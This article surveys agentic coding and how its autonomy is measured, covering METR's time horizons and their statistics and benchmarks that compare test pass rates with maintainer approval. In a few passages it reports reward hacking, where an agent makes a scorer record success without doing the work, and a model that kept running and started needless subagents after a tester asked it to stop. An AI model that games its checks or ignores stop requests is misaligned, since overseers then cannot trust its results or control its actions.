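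Programmers can also use AI heavily and still have a low opinion of the results. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu writes that he has used AI heavily since November, and that agents do things that would get a person fired immediately. Even Karpathy advised programmers to watch the models "like a hawk" on code that matters. He found that they made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and that they sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He had complained of some of these faults in October. He benefited mainly from being able to attempt more projects, and less from finishing the same ones faster.

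These accounts are good evidence that programmers changed how they work. Programmers know whether they still write code by hand, and several of those who gave these accounts had been sceptical and had little reason to pretend they had changed their minds. A finished program that others can inspect also shows that an agent and its user could produce it at least once.

These accounts are much weaker evidence of how large the change was. Karpathy's 80% and 20% are his own estimates, and neither he nor Willison reports how many tasks the agents attempted and failed. People can also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial that Gradient Institute cites, developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they were faster. The accounts are also not fully independent. Fowler quotes Willison, who reproduces Karpathy, Ford and Woolf under a heading about the November inflection, so a reader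 who counts these articles may count the same few opinions twice. The articles may also overrepresent programmers who noticed a change, because those who saw none had less reason to write about it.

Later accounts also make November 2025 look less exceptional. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Boris Cherny, the Anthropic employee who created Claude Code, called it the biggest step he had felt since Opus 4.5. Karpathy compared it to the November step, according to the newsletter *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic customer story, an engineer at Cognition counted it among the true step changes that come about once a year. Users may be reporting a series of thresholds, each for a different kind of task.

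### Agents and agent teams in 2026

In 2026, developers made long runs easier to supervise and to divide among agents. According to Dubach, Claude Opus 4.6 could take up to a million tokens of input, five times the limit of Opus 4.5, and Claude Code gained "Agent Teams" that work in parallel. Users could correct GPT-5.3-Codex during a run without losing its progress, according to OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*. The first version of the Codex agent, in May 2025, did not allow this. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex.

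Costs matter more as runs lengthen, because an agent resends much of the same material each time it calls the model. Providers charge less for this repeated input if they can store it temporarily in a cache. TechSpot reports that Anthropic cut the price of reading cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens with Fable 5.1. Rereading 100 million cached tokens during a long run would therefore cost $25 instead of $100, with no change in what the model can do.

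In November 2026 the newest models for this work were Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Both OpenAI models are available in GitHub Copilot, which began by completing lines of code. GitHub's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026) presents them as models for agentic coding and code review, and reports that in early testing Sol caught nearly twice as many real faults in review as its predecessor. Compaction and the use of several agents are now standard enough that OpenAI's documentation for *GPT-6.2* lists a guide to each.

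Anthropic's most ambitious demonstration was an operating system, the basic software that runs a computer. Yu (2026), in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the company's engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents that wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows and installer. Because this is a single success that the company chose to publish, it shows that such a run is possible but not how often one would succeed.

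Using more agents can also be wasteful. The technology publication Every tested Fable 5.1 in September and found that, at its highest effort setting, the model started subagents it did not need and kept going when the tester asked it to stop and explain. One of the reviewers had found its predecessor, Fable 5, good for long tasks but hard to use in sessions with frequent exchanges.

Completed work can also become outdated immediately. In November 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, responded to projects in which agents had rewritten it in Rust. In a post that Willison quotes, he counted 185,000 lines of the original code and 340,000 lines of Rust. During the roughly three weeks the conversion took, curl's developers merged more than 300 changes, including over 200 bug fixes that none of the rewrites contained. Stenberg expected about as many fixes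 in the following month and asked whether the rewrites would keep up.

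## Measuring autonomy by the length of tasks

The programmers who noticed a change in late 2025 had no common unit for measuring it. METR, the nonprofit cited earlier for its Claude Opus 4.5 estimate, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. For example, METR expects an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour.

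Task length puts very different models on one scale. GPT-2, from 2019, could complete only tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, while agents in 2026 complete tasks that take days. An ordinary benchmark could not compare them, because it would be far too hard for GPT-2 or far too easy for the agents. The idea of expressing ability in terms of something outside the test is older than language models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) mentions the Lexile scale for reading as an earlier attempt.

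### Timing people and testing agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It used 170 tasks, including 66 shorter ones written for the study. The rest came from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, and RE-Bench, its set of research problems in machine learning. The short tasks are things like looking up a fact. One eight-hour task is to write custom code that lets a trading tool use graphics chips without losing any of its functions. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

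METR first measures how long people take to do the tasks. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to work as fast as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts at about four per task.

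METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. One slow worker affects this result less than it would an ordinary average. If three people finish in one, one and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and twenty minutes. For 29% of the tasks in the 2026 version, METR has no valid human times and uses substitutes such as an expert's estimate.

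METR's staff then use a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Next, they run the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set, with limits on tokens and time, and afterwards check that the token limit was not too low.

METR's staff also look for reward hacks, in which an agent gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the intended work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not measure every release. In May 2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so its chart is an incomplete record of the best models.

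### From successes and failures to one number

After these steps METR has, for each agent, a list of tasks with their human times and the result of every run. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Nguyen and Fithian write it as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. A more capable agent has a higher α, and the slope β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, going from one minute to two lowers the log-odds by the same amount as going from four hours to eight.

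At a 50% chance of success the odds are even and the left side is zero. The 50% horizon is therefore

h₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

and the horizon for any other success rate q is

h_q = h₅₀ / 2^(ln(q / (1 − q)) / β)

METR fits α and β separately for each agent. It also gives less weight to similar tasks. The 228 tasks in the 2026 version belong to 79 families, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of nine tasks counts as three.

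Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. That makes it 137 / 2^2.31, or about 28 minutes. On the same curve, the agent would succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks, 38% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks.

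The 137-minute figure is METR's original result for GPT-5. According to a forum post that relays METR's figures (tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*), the model's measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes, close to the value in the illustration.

A user who wants to leave an agent unsupervised might prefer a 99% horizon, which in the illustration would be only about 40 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result considerably.

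Even the 80% horizon can mislead, because better results on very hard tasks can lower it. METR describes the curve with only two numbers, so it cannot fit the top and bottom separately, as Thomas Kwa, first author of the original paper, explained in a January 2026 note for METR (2026). Suppose the agent in the illustration starts to solve some very long tasks, and the new fit has a 50% horizon of 180 minutes and a slope of 0.4. The 80% horizon would drop from 28 minutes to 16, even though the agent had not become worse at any task. Kwa described the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought and wrote that a more flexible curve would be better. METR had kept the simple one partly to make its methods easy to understand.

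### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Agents look up less and often write in one go code that a person would build in stages.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every two-hour task, or that it always solves the same half of them. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their analysis, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the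 roughly 60% expected if task length alone set the chance of success. Some other feature of the tasks, such as the skills they need, must matter a great deal. A user who runs a failed task again will therefore often see the agent fail again.

METR's time horizon measures performance on its own set of tasks, not on all intellectual work of the same length. These tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with a clear goal that a program can check. When METR examined other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an agent with a horizon of hours in one kind of work might have one of minutes or seconds in another. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimates separate horizons for cybersecurity tasks.

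Outside software, the time a task takes a person can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. In METR's own tests on understanding video, the time a person needed had little relation to whether the models succeeded. A horizon in minutes would mean little on such tasks, since a model might fail a one-minute task and solve a one-hour task.

The people METR times are also new to the project. METR compares them with a new hire or a freelance contractor who has the instructions but none of the background. The programmer who maintains the calendar program from the first section might fix its time-zone fault in twenty minutes, while a stranger who first has to find the right file might need two hours. METR would count the repair as a two-hour task, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can save the maintainer much less than two hours.

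An agent with an eight-hour horizon could not do a person's job for a day, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks with less structure, and METR later found that agents' results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

### March 2025 to May 2026: the growth and the ceiling

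In March 2025 the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Going from GPT-2's two seconds to 50 minutes takes between ten and eleven doublings, or about six years at that rate. The 80% horizons followed a similar trend but were about one-fifth as long.

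This gap helps explain why models could do impressive things and still disappoint in daily use. When METR announced the paper (2025), it noted that the best models could complete some tasks that take experts hours, but were reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes. One success is enough for a demonstration, but people who delegate work all day need the model to succeed nearly every time.

METR released a revised version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or the task was easy to cheat on. It also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source testing program from the UK AI Security Institute. The table compares the two versions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

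| | Version of March 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 minutes (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
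| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed. The new estimate is still within the earlier confidence interval, so the two are consistent, but comparing horizons from different versions of the measurement would be misleading. METR attributes such changes mainly to the revised set of tasks and to chance differences between runs.

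The faster growth since 2023 also depends on the choice of tasks. On the new set, older models such as GPT-4 did worse and recent ones did better, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The long-run figure stayed at 196 days partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Changing the testing software mattered less. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. With the new software, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates, and both did better with the old software, probably because its harness suited them.

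The larger problem was that METR had few tasks left that models still failed. It needs both tasks that an agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails to estimate the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours in the set, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. The estimate therefore depended on a handful of tasks, and METR had only guessed how long a person would take on most of the long ones.

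In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR acknowledged that it needed much longer tasks. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme curve fits. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. In a note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry took this as an example of how sensitive the results had become to choices in the analysis.

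On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Models with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours might have received similar measurements.

Longer tasks are expensive to make. A participant in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimated that the existing human timings, which are incomplete, took several researcher-years. METR would have to pay for about 160 hours of expert work to time four people on a task that takes one working week, and some of the four might fail.

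### The November 2026 update

METR published its next version on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

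Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven-month doubling time.

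The 3.6-month doubling time, about 110 days, is between the January estimates for models released since 2023 (131 days) and since 2024 (89 days), so it does not show that growth sped up during 2026. The March 2025 paper gave a doubling time of seven months, not the four that news reports on the update attribute to the original chart. Four months matches the later estimates for models released since 2023.

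In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she expected it to exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The result, a working week of about 40 hours, was near the top of her January range and well below her March forecast. The comparison is loose because she was forecasting results on the older kind of task.

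Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates. METR has extended the scale by relying more on experts' estimates, and errors in them would directly affect the time horizons calculated for the best models.

METR also tested models on work that requires judgment, and the results were weaker. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, but its own researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. However, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

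A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning works best on answers that a program can check. It is harder to apply to choices that may take months to prove right or wrong, such as which research direction to pursue. But METR has only a few judgment tasks, so it cannot yet say how fast models are improving at them. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original set.

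### How much the statistics can bear

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a spline, a smooth curve whose slope can change to fit the data. They also used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from right and wrong answers.

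They found that tasks get harder fairly steadily as the time they take humans increases, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely changes. A model that can handle the two-minute tasks can therefore handle many of the thirty-minute ones. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as equal tenfold steps.

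To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves to some of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Their curves predicted better than a version of METR's on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 period, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

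This is a serious criticism of the middle of METR's chart, but it does not undermine the exponential trend and barely affects the latest models, for which the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without using minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. The chart therefore seems to rank models' ability well, even where its estimates in minutes are doubtful.

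This finding is more worrying for the longer tasks of November, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours. If it flattens again between, say, one week and one month, a small improvement could look like a fourfold jump in task length.

In a second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) objected that METR treats each task's human completion time as exact, even when it comes from a few people or a guess. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, and the 137-minute agent's horizon could be anywhere from one hour to more than five.

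METR's task times also leave out failed human attempts. If one person finishes a task in three hours and another gives up after six, METR records three hours, even though the task was clearly harder for the second person. Accounting for such failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, which would put the 137-minute agent at roughly 175 to 200 minutes. In the other direction, METR acknowledges that its times are probably too long for an expert who already has the context. The two errors do not simply cancel, because the first concerns how many newcomers could do the task at all and the second concerns how quickly an insider could do it.

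The doubling time is much more robust, moving by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If all the human times are too short by half, every horizon is too short by half, but the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger programmers, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data cannot rule out. In that case the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating the growth.

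Even a robust past trend is a weak guide to the future. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR had found in 2025 that an exponential curve fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR does not fit a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the plateau. Exponential forecasts also depend on the doubling time. Starting from 40 hours, a year of growth leads to about 130 hours with a seven-month doubling time and about 400 hours with a 3.6-month doubling time.

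### Whether a month-long task exists

Human time may also stop being a good measure of difficulty for very long tasks. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split up the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. A simple browser game, which takes about eight hours to build, is somewhat easier to divide, and a month of work usually splits into parts that different people can do at the same time. Large software projects may then resemble a school test with a hundred questions, which takes a long time but is no harder than its hardest question.

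METR excludes tasks that are obviously collections of shorter ones, such as a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row. But real projects fall somewhere between that and a single unbroken piece of reasoning, and METR has no sharp rule for deciding which ones count as a single long task.

If long projects break down in this way, agents that can reliably complete tasks of about 80 hours might be able to work on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. Still, she expects it to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, since agents are cheap and can keep far more detailed records than people would tolerate.

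A METR staff member has proposed measuring a task's length by the time a large team, rather than one person, would need to finish it. A project that takes one programmer a year but a team of twenty a month would then count as a month-long task. A mathematical problem that more people could not solve any faster would keep its full length.

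## Passing the tests and producing acceptable work

Most of the scores described so far, including most of those behind METR's time horizons, come from automatic tests. These tests show whether code behaves correctly in the cases they cover. A maintainer deciding whether to merge a change also considers what the tests leave out, so an agent can pass every test and still return work that a person has to repair or throw away.

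### Why a maintainer refuses a working change

Some changes contain faults that the tests miss. An agent could repair the calendar program from the first section by adding thirteen hours to every time it shows in Auckland. A test with a January date would pass, but the calendar would run an hour fast in July, after New Zealand's clocks had gone back.

Other changes behave correctly but leave work for somebody else. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent that wrote a function for cutting up text without splitting an emoji. The function passed the project's 26 tests and did the same job as the human version. But the agent had ignored an existing function that did part of the work, added needless checks, and failed to write adequate tests or documentation.

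An agent can also misread a project's requirements. Another issue in the same study called for a function that applies an operation to every item in a list, but didn't specify what the function should return. The agent's version returned the list, while the version by the project's own programmer returned nothing, and no test covered the difference.

Poorly structured code may cause trouble only later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maintainer who wants every warning in a program to go through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each.

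### METR's comparison of tests and manual review

In August 2025, METR measured how often such problems occur in work that passes its tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a basic harness, attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects (15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis). The issues had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model's work passed the original programmers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of runs (95% confidence interval: 19% to 57%).

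The researchers then read one randomly chosen run for each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge. They found these problems:

| Problem | In the 4 changes that passed the tests | In the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Inadequate tests | 4 | 10 |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 3 | 8 (of 9 that needed it) |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 | 8 |
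| Other problems of code quality | 2 | 7 |

Apart from core functionality, the changes that passed the tests had much the same problems as those that failed. Three of the four passing changes had formatting or typing errors, although the agent was instructed to run the project's formatting checks. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took.

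Four passing changes are too few to establish how large the gap is. The reviewers were also METR staff who did not maintain the projects, and they tested only one model, now nearly two years old.

### Maintainers judge changes that passed SWE-bench

In a larger study from March 2026, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers to review 296 changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. Two maintained scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest. The changes covered 95 issues, and the main analysis counted any change that failed the tests as refused.

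METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub as they would ordinary pull requests, except that they could not run the project's automated checks. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR treated the shortfall from 100% as noise in reviewing and divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for it. Its averages imply that the models passed the tests on 57.6% of tasks and produced an acceptable change on 22.7%. Dividing 22.7% by 0.68 gives 33.4%, which is 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, the gap METR reported.

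The headline finding that maintainers would refuse roughly half of passing changes already includes this adjustment. Without it, the same averages imply that they refused about 60%.

The five models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By December 2026 the oldest was about two and a half years old and the newest more than a year old. All five predate the models that programmers credit with the turning point of late 2025.

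Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not properly solve the problem. More of Claude Opus 4's failures concerned code quality alone, and Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. These estimates are less stable than METR's usual ones because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but the difference between the two is large.

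### A benchmark with maintainers' standards

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company behind the Devin agent, turns maintainers' judgments into a test that anyone with access can repeat on a new model. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. A change scores zero if it fails any condition the maintainer requires for acceptance. Otherwise, it earns points for other qualities, such as readability, some of which a language model judges.

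Lu and colleagues also check the agent's own tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where a useful test should fail. Another check limits which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model can adapt the benchmark's tests to the agent's code so that valid solutions don't fail for using different names.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter standards. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. On version 1.1, they scored 54.6% and 53.3%. These figures are average points, not acceptance rates. The share of changes that meet every required condition must be at least as high as the score, because a change that meets them all can still lose points for style.

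FrontierCode's tasks are also hard, so a low score doesn't show that quality was the obstacle. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the company's model scores 50% on FrontierCode 1.1. It scores 92.8% on one version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and 27.3% on a later version. METR's maintainer study avoids this problem by applying two standards to the same changes.

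### Larger changes and repeated changes

Most benchmarks end after a single change, so they can't show whether an agent's code is a good basis for the next change. Several newer benchmarks use larger tasks or continue for many rounds.

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to take a project from one release to the next. Its 48 tasks come from seven Python projects, and the original changes touched 21 files on average. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of these tasks, and the newer GPT-5.4 solved 25%. The highest reported score is 39.6%, for the open-weight model GLM-4.7, which solved only 4.2% in a different harness. The 39.6% figure is doubtful because the paper also reports that about 64% of the tasks were not solved by any combination of model and harness, which would limit any score to about 36%.

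SWE-EVO uses larger tasks, but it still grades them with tests and does not measure code quality. Its results suggest that agents often misunderstand what a release requires. A language model classified GPT-5's failed runs and attributed over 60% of them to trouble following the instructions.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, test whether agents break existing features as they add new ones. Each of the 100 tasks covers an average of 233 days of a project's real history. One agent compares the code with the later version's tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent implements them, and the cycle can repeat 20 times. After each round, progress is

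a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀)

where n is the number of tests that pass now, n₀ the number that passed at the start and n* the number that pass in the real later version. If a project starts with 100 passing tests, the later version passes 150 and the agent's code passes 125, then a is 0.5. (A different formula applies if the code falls below its starting point.) The final score averages a over the rounds and can give later rounds more weight, so that early shortcuts cost more.

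Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had previously passed. Only two Claude Opus models managed more than half. Chen and colleagues also compared the models' code for the problems they solved with the human code. Fifteen models did better than people on surface style, such as line length and naming, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that penalises complexity.

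In *SWE-Chain* (2026), an agent upgrades a Python package through a series of releases, building each version on its own previous one. The benchmark has 155 upgrades across 12 series. In runs from April and May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour and GPT-5.5 passed 57.5%. Opus 4.7 also broke roughly one previously passing test for every four new-behaviour tests it passed.

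*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide how to structure the program from the start. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then extends it to JavaScript and C++, and eventually to Go, Rust and Java. An agent that designs every part of the tool for Python files alone may pass the first stage but then have to rewrite most of the code. At each stage, the agent can see its earlier code but not the hidden tests or the earlier conversation.

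The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages, and no agent completed a whole problem. This standard is strict because it includes tests from earlier stages, so an early fault can cause failures at every later stage. When the researchers ignored those earlier tests, GPT-5.5's rate was 28.1%.

Orlanski and colleagues also measure structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most tangled functions. They give each function a weight:

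weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with more than 10 paths. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. It rose during 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the open-source projects. The comparison is loose, because the open-source projects did different jobs and a single stage of the benchmark can add much more than an ordinary change.

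### Whether poor structure makes later work harder

Complexity is a weak reason to reject a change unless it causes problems later. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested its effects in a controlled experiment in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They then gave each agent the same follow-up issue twice, once with the human code and once with the code the agent had written. Both versions had passed the same tests for existing behaviour.

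The agents usually did worse on their own code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, and the average was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for restructuring. In a few comparisons, they did as well or better on their own code. The four models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both more than a year old by December 2026.

Standard complexity measures mostly failed to predict which follow-up tasks would go wrong. Small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors were better predictors. A maintainer's objection to agent code may therefore be justified even when the code's complexity score is good, and a bad erosion score doesn't necessarily mean the next change will fail.

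Low scores on long tasks may also simply result from ordinary errors compounding, as in the earlier example of 20 steps, even if the later steps are no harder. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) therefore propose comparing an agent's actual success rate with the rate predicted from its results on the separate steps before attributing a low score to the task's length.

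However, simple compounding can't explain everything. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark of linked bugs that scores each bug separately. Agents solved 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures were on bugs that the same agents had solved from correct code.

### Whether the scores overstate autonomy

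A test score counts a change that passes the tests as a success, even if a maintainer refuses it or someone must spend 26 minutes repairing it. Neither case is end-to-end completion, so the score overstates how much work people can hand over without repairing it or sending it back. The size of the overstatement depends on several things.

Maintainers also reject some changes written by people. The 68% baseline accounts for this, but it comes from only 47 changes and could easily be 13 points too high or too low. If the true rate were 55%, the gap in METR's maintainer study would shrink from 24 points to about 16. The human changes also had an advantage because they were the versions that projects had eventually merged, often after review.

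*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) also finds a gap in real projects, which merged 41% of agents' performance fixes and 80% of people's. Among fixes that a reviewer had approved, the rates were almost equal, at 95% and 96%. Among those without an approval, projects merged 12% of the agents' fixes and 61% of the people's. Some of those people may have been trusted members who could merge their own work, so part of the gap may reflect who submitted the fix. Projects that use agents may also differ from those that don't, which is why *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) recommends making such comparisons within projects.

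The lack of review comments is a more serious objection. A human contributor whose change is refused usually learns why and tries again, but the agents in METR's studies had one attempt. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. In *SWE-Chain*, Opus 4.7 broke roughly half as many old tests for each new test it passed when it had one chance to repair errors that stopped the code from running.

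Instructions to write cleaner code can also lower the pass rate, though. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for human projects, but the share of stages it passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

If an agent produces an acceptable change after review comments, it was able to make that change. But somebody had to find the faults and explain them, which is part of the checking an agent must do itself when it completes a task end to end. The objection therefore counts strongly against the claim that agents can't produce good code, but much less against the claim that test scores overstate what they do unattended.

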